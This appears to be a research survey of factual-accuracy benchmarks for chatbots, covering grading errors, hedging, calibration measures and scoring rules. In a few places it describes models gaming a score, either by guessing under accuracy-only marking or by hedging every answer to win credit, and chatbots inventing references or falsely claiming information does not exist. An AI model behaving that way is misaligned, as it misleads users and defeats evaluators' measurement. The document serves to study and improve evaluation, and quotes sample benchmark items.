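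Low scores on SealQA could come from hard questions, faulty reference answers or both. Pham and colleagues asked five researchers who had not written any questions to answer a sample of 50. With open web search, their answers matched the reference answer 38.8% of the time on average. When they also had five web pages, one containing the correct answer, the average rose only to 50.4%. By comparison, the third trainer for SimpleQA matched 94.4% of the reference answers. SealQA's questions involve much more reasoning, and the researchers had only 15 minutes for each, so the difference doesn't show that its reference answers are wrong. But independent agreement, the main evidence for SimpleQA's reference answers, is much weaker for SealQA's. The best evidence that many of SealQA's reference answers are sound is that GPT-5 with search later matched 43.2% of those in the hardest set.

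### When the grader misapplies a sound answer

Graders make some mistakes because they compare wording instead of meaning. *AusClinBench* had 11 free-text items that its program marked correct only if the response exactly matched the reference answer. When *AusClinBench* converted one of these to multiple choice, the share of models answering it correctly rose from 0% to 96%. The models may have already known the answer, or seeing the options may have made the question easier. Another converted item remained hard, with 11 of 28 models answering correctly, so showing the options did not always reveal the answer.

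A language model is better at recognising a paraphrase, but it may grade inconsistently when a reply goes beyond the reference answer. Haas and colleagues graded the same replies ten times with OpenAI's instructions and examined those whose grades varied most. One reply correctly named Sri Prakasa as the governor of Assam from February to May 1949, then added that his term had continued until 1950. The grades for this reply varied because of the addition, although it did not change the answer. The revised instructions tell the grader to consider only the part of the reply that directly answers the question.

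Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, studied what happens when a grader treats a short reference answer as if it were the whole truth. They were interested in tests of software that detects hallucinations, meaning false or invented statements by a language model. To build such a test, researchers usually collect a model's answers and have an automatic grader label each one by comparing it with a reference answer. Valjakka and colleagues distinguish two standards the grader might use:

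- Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference answer does not support.
- Under factual correctness, an answer is a hallucination if it contradicts the reference answer or includes a specific claim that is false.

The two standards give different results for true additions. If the reference answer is "Paris" and the reply is "Paris, on the Seine", the addition is true, but the reference doesn't support it.

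The researchers took 300 questions from three tests and collected an answer to each from three small models. One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, using outside sources where necessary. A second person independently labelled 300 of them and agreed on 90.3%. Seven language models then graded the answers under each standard. The table totals the results for two of these seven models across all 900 answers.

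| Grader and standard | Acceptable answers labelled hallucinations | Hallucinations missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reference faithfulness | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, factual correctness | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reference faithfulness | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual correctness | 54 | 58 |

GPT-5.4 did much worse than Claude under the faithfulness instructions, probably because it followed them more literally. The instructions defined any unsupported claim as a hallucination and forbade outside knowledge, so most of GPT-5.4's 381 "mistakes" may have been correct applications of the wrong standard. In an experiment with GPT-5 mini, Valjakka and colleagues found that changing the standard made a detectable difference, but adding structure to the faithfulness instructions did not. They also removed the extra material from some answers and graded them again under the faithfulness standard,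 and the share of acceptable answers labelled as hallucinations fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

Even with clear instructions, the small model Llama 3 8B missed far more hallucinations under the factual-correctness standard, including 117 of the 153 in one model's answers.

SimpleQA's grading rules allow true additions to the reference answer, but they can also allow false ones. "Paris, founded in 1887" would count as correct on SimpleQA if the reference answer were "Paris", while Valjakka and colleagues label it a hallucination because the date is false. SimpleQA's rule is reasonable for measuring whether a model knows the requested fact, but it is a poor guide to whether the whole reply is reliable.

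### Finding faulty reference answers

Models tend to miss faulty items, so their misses also help test makers find them. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) examined the 45 examples in a labelled text dataset whose labels a large model rated least likely, and found that three-quarters of those labels were wrong. Deleting or correcting such items makes a test better than keeping them as "hard" questions.

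Models should only flag suspect reference answers, because they can be wrong too. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a review of a test in which systems decide which meaning a word has in a sentence. A panel of models ranked 4,917 items by how strongly their predictions conflicted with the existing labels, and human experts decided the most suspicious cases. On the 211 items whose labels changed, GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost 5. The method partly explains this gain, because the experts mostly reviewed items where models had disagreed with the old label.

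This method will miss a false reference answer if the models have learned the same mistake. Suppose an old field guide gives the wrong date for a toad's renaming, several websites copy it, and both the question writer and the models rely on those websites. The models will match the reference answer, and nobody will review it. Test makers should also check a random sample of the questions that models appear to answer correctly, using sources that did not copy from one another.

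## Hedged answers and advice to check a source

Even when a question is clear and its reference answer is right, a chatbot may give a reply that falls somewhere between answering and declining. Researchers often call all such replies hedging, but there are several kinds, which the question "What is the scientific name of the cane toad?" can illustrate.

- A hedge on one answer: "Probably *Rhinella marina*."
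- A list of candidates: "Either *Chaunus marinus* or *Rhinella marina*."
- A clarifying question: "Do you want the current name or an older one?"
- An abstention: "I don't know."
- Advice to check: "Look it up in a current amphibian database." A chatbot can add this to any of the other four, or to an answer it gives without any doubt.

A clarifying question is strictly a kind of abstention, since it gives no answer, but the user can get one by replying.

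Published figures sometimes blur these differences. The SimpleQA Verified results from Haas and colleagues include a column headed "Hedged", which is the share of questions each model did not attempt. An answer such as "Probably Michio Sugeno" counts as an attempt, so the column does not show how often a model expressed doubt about the answers it gave.

### How SimpleQA Verified grades hedged replies

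The grading prompt for SimpleQA Verified explains each grade mainly through sample replies to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. The reference answer is Malia and Sasha. Wei and colleagues wrote the original prompt in 2024, and Haas and colleagues revised it in 2025.

| Reply | Grade in 2024 | Grade in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives both names but is unsure and "would have to double check" | Correct | Correct |
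| Suggests the name James and recommends confirming it | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Suggests Betsy and Olivia, then asks if that is right | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Doesn't know the names but puts the number of children at three | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Offers three pairs of names, one of them right, without choosing | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| Asks which Obama the user means | Not attempted | Not attempted |
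| Names Malia and is unsure about the other child | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| Cannot find the information | No example | Not attempted |
| Comments on how to refer to Obama, then gives both names | No example | Correct |

When a reply commits to one complete answer, its grade depends only on whether that answer is right, even if the reply also hedges or advises checking a source. The 2024 prompt already had this rule.

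The main change in 2025 was to the grading of replies that list several candidate answers. The old prompt allowed hedging only if the reply contained nothing incorrect. Under the new one, a reply may mention several candidates as long as it eventually settles on one, which the grader then judges. "It could be Malia and Jackie, but Malia and Sasha is more likely" is therefore graded as correct. A reply that never settles on a candidate is graded as not attempted. Haas and colleagues wanted graders to treat such lists consistently, so that a model could not gain by naming every possibility.

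The 2025 rule grades lists less harshly than the old one. In the earlier example, a model answered 50 of 100 questions correctly and 30 incorrectly and did not attempt 20. If five of the 30 incorrect replies were lists that didn't settle on one answer, the 2025 rule would count them as not attempted. Accuracy would stay at 0.50, while attempted accuracy would rise from 0.625 to 0.667 and F1 from 0.556 to 0.571.

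The other changes to the prompt that affect hedged replies are smaller. A reply can now correct the question without risking a loss of credit, as long as it then gives the reference answer. The prompt also includes more examples of abstention.

Hedges do change the grade in two special cases, both from 2024. "Malia" alone is graded "incorrect", but naming Malia and admitting doubt about the other child is graded "not attempted". This seems fair, because the first reply implies that there is only one child. In the other case, a paper has about 120,000 citations. "100k" is graded "incorrect", but "around 100k" is graded "not attempted", on the grounds that it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference answer. This is harder to defend, because either reply would give a user roughly the same wrong idea.

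### Replies that are hard to grade

Haas and colleagues graded each reply ten times at a temperature of 2.0 to expose the weak points in OpenAI's prompt. Temperature controls how random a language model's output is, and 2.0 is a high setting. Even so, a clear-cut reply should get the same grade nearly every time. The researchers found four recurring patterns among the replies whose grades varied most.

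The grader was inconsistent on two of the patterns, marking some replies correct and others incorrect. In the first, the reply gave the right answer but added information or corrected an assumption in the question, as in the governor of Assam example. In the second, the reply gave a number close to the reference answer. For example, one reply said the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon classified 180 stars an hour, while the reference answer was 200.

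In the other two patterns, the grader could not settle whether the model had attempted the question:

- The reply claims that the information does not exist or is hard to find. Asked for the full name of the Colombian footballer Juan Guzmán, born in 1988, a model replied that it could find no such player in the major databases. It suggested that the name might be slightly different or that he had played at a lower level. The reference answer is Juan Pablo Guzmán Perdomo.
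- The reply is a soft refusal. Asked how many years the character Burt worked in his department in the television series *Severance*, a model replied that the show never gives an exact number, only that he had been there a very long time. The reference answer is 7.

The 2025 prompt steers graders towards "not attempted" for replies like these. That is reasonable in a test of memory, since neither reply contains the fact. But if the reference answer is right, the *Severance* reply also makes a false claim about the show, and a user who believes it will stop looking for the number. A reply of "I don't know" would get the same grade and do less harm.

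When a question rests on a false premise, a chatbot may be right to say that no answer exists. An evaluator could label such claims separately and check them against the sources.

The ten gradings show which replies are difficult to grade, but the high temperature exaggerates the disagreement among the gradings, so they don't show how often an ordinary run would misgrade those replies.

### The argument for counting hedges

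SimpleQA Verified gives "*Rhinella marina*" and "I think it's *Rhinella marina*, but I'm not sure" the same grade. The case against doing so has five steps:

1. A good factual reply leaves the user believing the right answer, about as strongly as the chance that it is right would justify.
2. Hedges change how strongly the user believes an answer.
3. So two replies that give the same answer with different hedges can differ in quality.
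4. A grader that ignores hedges gives both replies the same grade.
5. So the grade leaves out something that matters to the user.

There is good evidence that people rely less on hedged answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 96% of the time when it was introduced with "I am certain it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% with "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

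At these rates, models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how many of their errors users rely on. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. The first begins every answer with "I am certain it's". The second does the same, except that it begins 30 of its 40 wrong answers with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Users would rely on about 38 of the first model's errors (40 × 0.96) and about 11 of the second's (10 × 0.96 + 30 × 0.04).

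Step 1 is the most open to dispute. Someone who only wants to measure how much a model retains from training can ignore hedges, because what a user ends up believing doesn't matter for that purpose. The argument applies to tests meant to show how well a chatbot informs people.

### When hedges are boilerplate

One objection is that chatbots often hedge out of habit. The reply about James in the grading prompt ends with a warning that the model may not reflect the most current information. A chatbot could attach that sentence to every answer, and users would then learn nothing from it about any particular one. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models hedged little and used hedging words inconsistently. In one of these experiments, the models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations.

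Some hedges are boilerplate, so a hedge shouldn't earn credit just for being there. But evaluators shouldn't ignore hedges, because they can measure whether a model's hedges carry information. Tao, Yeh and colleagues published a way to do this in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (September 2025). They had four chatbots write answers to SimpleQA questions at five levels of confidence, then asked crowdworkers to rate how confident a sample of the answers sounded, from 0 to 100. They used these ratings to train a small program to score how confident any reply sounds. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 when they asked GPT-5 for the score directly.

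They used these scores to calculate two measures. The first, expected calibration error (ECE), is the average gap between how confident the replies sound and how often they are right. The evaluator sorts the replies into groups with similar confidence and calculates:

ECE = Σ (share of replies in the group) × |accuracy of the group − average confidence of the group|

For example, suppose 80% of a model's replies sound 90% confident and are right 60% of the time, while the other 20% sound 50% confident and are right 40% of the time. The ECE, for which lower is better, is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26.

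The second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer sounds more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A model that hedged in the same way whether it was right or wrong would score about 0.5, and one that hedged every wrong answer more heavily than any right one would score 1.

The table shows results on SimpleQA for three models, first with a plain question and then with an added instruction to hedge when uncertain.

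| Model | ECE, plain | ECE, told to hedge | AUROC, plain | AUROC, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

Without the instruction, the hedges of gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B were about as informative as a coin toss, so the objection was fair for both. That one instruction made Qwen's hedges much more useful, which suggests that the model could distinguish doubtful answers to some extent, but its hedges did not normally reflect this.

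GPT-5 mini's high AUROC is less impressive than it looks because Tao and colleagues counted abstentions as replies with zero confidence, and this model declines many hard questions. It did not attempt 59.6% of SimpleQA Verified. On two easier tests, its AUROC with a plain question was only 0.54 and 0.57. To measure hedges specifically, an evaluator would need to leave abstentions out.

### When readers interpret hedges differently

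A second objection is that no hedge has a fixed meaning. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on an answer 68% of the time after "I'm fairly sure it's" but 52% of the time after "I'm pretty sure it's", although few speakers would intend much difference between the two.

Tao and colleagues' data show how widely readings vary. They kept 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings they collected, mostly because they discarded any rating too far from the average that careful raters gave for that level of confidence. Some of the discarded ratings came from people who had ignored the instructions, but others probably came from people who read "I believe" as stronger or weaker than most do. The program's small error therefore applies to hedges that readers tend to agree on, and the program may do worse on the rest.

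In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (May 2026), Yeh, Dong and colleagues tried to measure the disagreement instead of removing it. They represent a hedge as a spread of the probabilities that different readers would assign to the answer, using a beta distribution, which is a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its average is α/(α + β), and a larger total α + β means that readers agree more closely.

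Their new measure, Faithfulness Divergence, captures how surprised readers would be to learn whether the answer was right. It adds 1 to α if the answer is right, or to β if it is wrong, and calculates how far the curve moves:

FD = (α + β) × KL(new curve, old curve)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Suppose readers agree closely that a hedge means about 80% (α = 8, β = 2). FD is then 1.80 if the answer is wrong and 0.12 if it is right, so the penalty for a confident-sounding error is 15 times that for a correct answer with the same wording.

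If readers still average 80% but disagree widely, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, FD falls to 0.90 for a wrong answer and 0.09 for a right one. A hedge that readers interpret inconsistently thus scores better in both cases, although it communicates less clearly. An evaluator who used FD would also need to report how much readers agree.

Yeh and colleagues also built a system that rewrites replies using hedges that match the estimated chance that the answer is right. It improved calibration by up to 58%. However, the researchers used language models instead of human readers to work out what each hedge conveys, and models' interpretations may vary less than people's.

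Readers interpret hedges differently, which limits how finely a grader can score them. Scoring "fairly sure" and "pretty sure" differently would be hard to justify. But differences in interpretation are far too small to explain the gap between 96% and 4%, and a grader could reliably sort replies into a few broad groups, such as no hedge, a mild hedge and a strong hedge.

### When hedging earns marks

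The third objection is that models will learn to exploit any credit for hedging. If a hedge halved the penalty for a wrong answer and did not lower the score for a right one, a developer could raise a model's score by training it to hedge everything. A bonus for advice to check a source would have the same effect, and users would get the boilerplate that the first objection describes.

The usual remedy is to give a correct answer less credit if it is hedged, so that hedging raises the expected score only when the answer is fairly likely to be wrong. The reduction has to be large enough to work, as does a penalty for wrong answers meant to discourage guessing. Ignoring hedges also leaves an incentive problem. Under the current SimpleQA rules, a confident guess and a tentative one earn the same grade, so the benchmark gives developers no reason to train models to express doubt.

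An evaluator can also keep the grades unchanged and report the AUROC of the hedges beside them. A model that hedged every answer equally would gain nothing, because its AUROC would be about 0.5.

### What users do after a hedge

People may rely less on a hedged answer without becoming better informed. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of them wrong. A quarter saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's uncertainty, shown as one figure for the whole answer, a figure for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. Everyone could open the links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

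None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Participants who saw no uncertainty display were right 65.7% of the time, and the other groups were right 61.7–64.8% of the time. Shading words increased agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%.

Showing uncertainty figures for each reasoning step had a different drawback, in that people checked outside sources less. It reduced the share of questions on which they searched the web from 34% to 25%, and they also opened fewer links. (The paper's numbers for links are inconsistent, but all are well below the 56% for the group that saw no uncertainty.) Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that a clear display of uncertainty may make people feel they can judge the answer without outside help.

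These displays used numbers and colours, and the estimates behind them were often overconfident, so the results may not apply to well-chosen words. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

Clarifying questions can make users less careful too. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot recommended products, flats and travel plans to 180 people, with or without asking two questions first. Two of each person's three recommendations broke a requirement the person had been given. Participants who had answered the questions were more satisfied, spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to miss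 faults in the parts of the decision that the questions had covered.

Users also check less than they think. In a study by Zheng and colleagues, 143 of 180 participants said they always or often compared options and checked details when working with AI. Yet only one of 21 people in a pilot study noticed a factual error that contradicted a source supplied with the response. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that some people who trusted chatbots accepted replies without checking even when they had the means to check, and that some tried to check a reply by asking the same chatbot again.

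Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for similar patterns in 489,283 chatbot replies from real conversations and in the messages users sent next. When a reply contained something to check and the user responded to it, the user asked for support or disputed it 28.7% of the time. Expressions of uncertainty were only weakly associated with asking for support rather than disputing the answer. Biswas and Lin could not see whether users opened links or searched elsewhere, so people may have checked more often than the transcripts suggest. The chatbots invoked an outside authority, such as research or experts, in 31.9% of these replies, but only 1.33% contained a written web address to help users check, although the saved records may be missing some links.

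If people check only a minority of replies, advice to check is useful mainly when it directs their attention to the right ones.

### Two tests of useful advice to check

The first test is whether the advice appears more often when the answer is wrong. The evaluator grades each answer without regard to the advice, then counts the replies in a two-by-two table. Here are invented figures for 200 answers:

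| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With advice to check | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Without advice | 96 | 32 | 128 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

This chatbot advised checking on 60% of its wrong answers (48 of 80) and 20% of its right ones (24 of 120). It is more useful for a user to know that 67% of the answers with the advice were wrong, compared with 25% of those without it. Checking all 72 answers with the advice would cover 48 of the 80 wrong answers, whereas checking 72 answers at random would cover about 29.

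Now suppose the chatbot had added the advice to 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, or 108 right answers and 72 wrong ones. The error rate would be 40% among answers with the advice and among those without it. The user would learn nothing from the advice, even though it would accompany more of the wrong answers than it does in the table.

The AUROC from earlier summarizes each chatbot's results in one number. For a signal that is either present or absent, it is the average of the share of wrong answers that include the advice and the share of right answers that don't. That gives (0.60 + 0.80)/2 = 0.70 for the first chatbot and (0.90 + 0.10)/2 = 0.50 for the second.

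The test needs a reasonable number of wrong answers, which may be hard to collect from a chatbot that can search the web. It also counts all advice attached to right answers as wasted, though some of it is useful. If a mistake would be dangerous, checking may be sensible even when the answer is very likely right. A user who gets the toad's current name may still benefit from a warning that older books use another one.

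The second test is whether the advice names the doubtful point and a source that would settle it. Compare two replies to the question about the 2010 Frank Rosenblatt Award:

- "Michio Sugeno. Please verify this with reliable sources."
- "Michio Sugeno. I'm confident that he received the award but less sure of the year, which the IEEE's list of past recipients would confirm."

The first reply leaves the user to work out what might be wrong and where to look, while the second leaves only one date to find in one list. SimpleQA Verified would mark both correct.

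To apply this test, a grader can check whether the reply identifies a specific point, whether it names a specific source, and whether that source exists and covers the point. The third check takes the most work, since somebody has to open the source, but it matters because chatbots can invent references. Some participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' study complained of broken links. The source should also be independent of the answer. Sending a user to the Wikipedia article that the model probably learned the fact from will confirm the answer even if the article is wrong.

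A chatbot can pass one test and fail the other by naming an excellent source every time, whether or not it has reason to doubt its answer, or by adding a vague "please verify" to exactly the answers that need checking. For niche questions, naming a good source is perhaps the more important test, since users are unlikely to know which sources on an obscure subject are reliable.

### Scoring transparency separately

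Full Fact, a UK fact-checking charity, scores how a chatbot presents its answers separately from whether they are right. It published the first results from its benchmark in October 2026, in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and, for this first report, assessed the replies to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

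They used five criteria:

- Factuality covers whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence properly.
- Transparency covers whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty, cites good sources, acknowledges its limits and separates fact from opinion.
- Timeliness covers whether the information is current and whether the chatbot recognises that its knowledge may be out of date.
- Consistency covers whether the answer stays materially the same from day to day and when the wording of the question changes.
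- Civic responsibility covers balance and the avoidance of misinformation on questions that matter to democracy.

With separate scores, an accurate answer that cites nothing can do well on factuality and badly on transparency. Adding a caveat to a wrong answer doesn't raise its factuality score, so hedging becomes a less attractive way to gain points.

Full Fact found that the chatbots answered many of the questions accurately but were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources. They sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Those last replies needed to state which nation's rules they described, as they would if answers were scored separately for each reading of the question. Adding a hedge such as "I think" would not have been enough.

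The transparency criterion is too broad to show whether a chatbot's hedges are useful. A chatbot that cites good sources but never expresses doubt could get the same score as one that does the opposite. Twenty-two questions, mostly about public life in one country, are also weak evidence of how chatbots handle niche facts. But asking the questions daily, unlike SimpleQA's single run, lets an evaluator compare a chatbot's answers over time. If its answers to the same question differ between Sunday and Monday, at least one is probably wrong, and the evaluator can check whether either was hedged.

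## Scoring rules and the behaviour each rewards

After a grader labels every reply, a scoring rule combines the labels into a total. The rule also determines how sure a model must be of an answer before giving it raises the expected score, and the common rules set very different thresholds.

### When an uncertain answer raises the score

Suppose a test has *N* questions, and a model has so far given *A* answers, *C* of them correct. It can answer the next question, with probability *p* of being right, or decline it.

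Accuracy is *C*/*N*, the share of questions answered correctly. An answer with probability *p* of being correct adds *p*/*N* to the expected score, and a wrong answer scores the same as no answer. Guessing therefore raises the model's expected score whenever *p* is above zero, even if the guess is a random year.

Attempted accuracy is *C*/*A*, the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions attempted. Answering one more question, with probability *p* of being right, changes the expected score to (*C* + *p*)/(*A* + 1), which is higher only if *p* > *C*/*A*. A model that has been right in 80% of its answers therefore lowers its expected score by answering a question it has a 70% chance of getting right. It can also raise its score by dropping its least certain answers, but each drop raises the threshold for the rest, until only the easiest questions are left. Used alone, attempted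 accuracy ranks a model that answers only five easy questions out of 100, all correctly, above one that answers all 100 and gets 95 right.

F1 falls between these two. The harmonic mean of *C*/*N* and *C*/*A* simplifies to:

F1 = 2*C* / (*N* + *A*)

One more answer changes the expected score to 2(*C* + *p*) / (*N* + *A* + 1). The score improves when *p* > *C*/(*N* + *A*), which is half the model's current F1. The model in the earlier example, with 50 correct answers from 80 attempts on 100 questions, has an F1 of 0.556, so its threshold is 0.278. If it answers the other 20 questions, its F1 rises to 112/200 = 0.56 with six right but falls to 0.54 with only four right.

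The F1 threshold is lowest for the models with the lowest F1 scores. A model with an F1 of 0.20 raises its score by answering whenever its chance of being correct is above 10%, while a nearly perfect model has a threshold just under 50%.

By choosing the penalty for wrong answers, the evaluator sets the confidence threshold above which answering raises a chatbot's expected score. If a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points, an answer with probability *p* of being correct has an expected score of *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) recommends a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*), which sets the threshold at *t*. A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, 0.75 needs 3 (misprinted as 2 in the paper) and 0.9 needs 9.

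| Rule | The model gains by answering when | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *p* > 0 | Answer everything |
| Attempted accuracy | *p* > current attempted accuracy | Answer only the surest question |
| F1 | *p* > half of current F1 | Answer unless the chance is low |
| Penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) | *p* > *t* | Answer when the chance exceeds *t* |

### Re-ranking the models of 2025

Haas and colleagues published enough detail about 13 models' results on SimpleQA Verified to recalculate their scores under a penalty. Newer models have superseded all 13, so the results are only an illustration here. The table gives points per 100 questions for seven of the models, with each model's rank among the 13 in brackets.

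| Model | Attempted | F1 | Wrong answer costs 1 | Wrong answer costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 55.6 (1) | 11.7 (1) | −75.5 (4) |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 52.3 (2) | 7.2 (2) | −80.2 (5) |
| o3 | 99.3% | 51.9 (3) | 3.9 (3) | −91.5 (7) |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.3% | 39.9 (4) | −19.7 (7) | −138.7 (8) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 28.3 (7) | 2.9 (4) | −29.7 (1) |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.4% | 24.6 (9) | −5.8 (5) | −52.0 (3) |
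| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.9% | 18.7 (11) | −8.9 (6) | −51.7 (2) |

Claude Opus 4 ranks seventh by F1, fourth when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, and first when it is 3 points. But with the 3-point penalty, every model scores below zero, so a model that answered nothing would beat them all. A model needs to be right in more than 75% of the answers it gives to score above zero under that rule, and the best of these models was right in 55.9%.

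Per 100 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about 36 more correct answers than Claude Opus 4 and 27 more wrong ones. This is as if its additional answers had a 57% chance of being right. Claude therefore scores higher than Gemini when the threshold is above 57%, which corresponds to a penalty of about 1.3 for each wrong answer.

This doesn't show that Claude would have won a test with a penalty of 3. Nobody told the models about a penalty, and Gemini might have declined more questions if someone had. Claude could also have raised its F1 by answering any question it declined where its chance of being right was above 14%.

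### FACTS: accuracy and the hedging rate

FACTS Parametric ranks models by accuracy but also reports F1, attempted accuracy and a "hedging rate", the share of questions a model did not attempt. Cheng and colleagues note that guessing is the best strategy for accuracy, while attempted accuracy encourages models to decline to answer. They compare two OpenAI models to show the difference.

| Model | Accuracy | Hedging rate | Attempted accuracy | F1 |
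|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% | 58.2% | 57.6 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 64.3% | 59.7 |

These figures imply that o3 gave about 11 more answers than GPT-5 per 100 questions but got only about one more right. If the extra answers were guesses, they had roughly a 12% chance of being right. That is enough to raise accuracy but well below the roughly 30% needed to raise F1, which is why o3 ranks higher on accuracy and GPT-5 on F1.

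Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each reply three times, and the score is the average, so a reply marked correct only twice can earn two-thirds of a mark. The grader's "unknown" label would matter more if wrong answers were penalised, because without it the grader would sometimes mark an unclear match as wrong and the reply would lose marks. The label doesn't help when the reference answer is false, because a true reply may clearly differ from it.

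### AA-Omniscience: subtracting wrong answers

AA-Omniscience's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Because a wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds, a model gains on average by answering when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, added new questions, and updated existing ones that were ambiguous or contained errors. Jackson and colleagues had presented automatic question writing as a strength of the original because people only needed to review and validate the results, but the reviewers evidently missed some faults.

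Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed these leaders on 1 November 2026:

| Measure | Leading models |
|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54; Claude Opus 5.5, 48; Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1, 68%; Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4%; Gemini 4 Carbon, 11%; Command A+, 14% |

By these figures, Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 68% of the questions and wrong on about 22%, while Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. Claude therefore leads on accuracy, but Gemini leads on net score and would do so at any penalty above about 0.5 for each wrong answer.

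A penalty of 1 can also hide a change in behaviour. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that, on the earlier version of the test, Fable 5.1 had higher accuracy than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but the same net score. It had given about one more wrong answer for each additional correct one.

Artificial Analysis calculates the hallucination rate by dividing a model's incorrect answers by all the questions it did not get right, including those it declined or answered only partly. This rate is easy to mistake for the chance that an answer is wrong. Suppose one model gets 80 questions right and ten wrong and declines ten, while another gets 40 right and ten wrong and declines 50. The first has a hallucination rate of 50% and the second 17%, but only 11% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with 20% of the second's. Somebody who relies on the answers is therefore better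 off with the first model.

Under this definition, a model can lower its score on the Intelligence Index, the company's overall ranking of models, by correctly answering a question it would otherwise have declined. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. A model that gets 68 of 100 questions right and 22 wrong and declines ten, much like Fable 5.1, earns 6.80 + 1.56 = 8.36 points. If it then answers one of the ten declined questions correctly, its accuracy rises to 69%, but its hallucination rate rises from 22/32 to 22/31, and its total falls to 8.35. The loss is tiny, but such a model cannot gain by attempting a question it had declined, even if its answer is certain to be right.

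### The argument that common scoring teaches guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that tests like these affect how chatbots behave as well as how they rank. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

The argument begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help a model work out the next person's. For such facts, the paper proves under simplified assumptions that a model whose probabilities fit its training data will have an error rate at least about as high as the share of its training examples whose fact appears only once. If a fifth of the birthday mentions in its training data are the only mention of that person's birthday, it will get at least about a fifth of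 birthday questions wrong. Niche questions are about this kind of fact.

A finished chatbot could avoid these errors by replying "I don't know". The paper notes that a program with a database and a calculator would never hallucinate if it declined every question they could not answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that accuracy can never reach 100%, because some real questions are unanswerable. Even a chatbot that knows more will therefore still need to decline some questions.

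Training after pretraining is supposed to teach models when to decline, but the paper argues that the main tests reward guessing instead. Under right-or-wrong marking, "I don't know" always earns zero and a guess might earn a point, so declining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes. The researchers found that nine of ten widely used tests marked this way. The tenth, WildBench, used a ten-point scale, on which "I don't know" might still score below a fair reply containing a hallucination. Developers who want to lead these rankings therefore have a reason to build models that guess, and adding one more specialised hallucination test does little to change that.

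The proposed remedy is to add penalties for wrong answers to the established tests and state them in the instructions, as some national examinations do. If the penalty is hidden, a model can't adjust its caution to match, and no single level of caution is best for every test. When the instructions give a threshold *t*, the best strategy on any test is to answer if the chance of being right exceeds *t*. Kalai and colleagues call a test with stated penalties an "open rubric" evaluation.

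Accuracy can have an open rubric too, as in Epoch AI's "guessing game" instruction, which sets *t* at zero. Epoch chose the wording by testing nine instructions and the bare question on 12 models.

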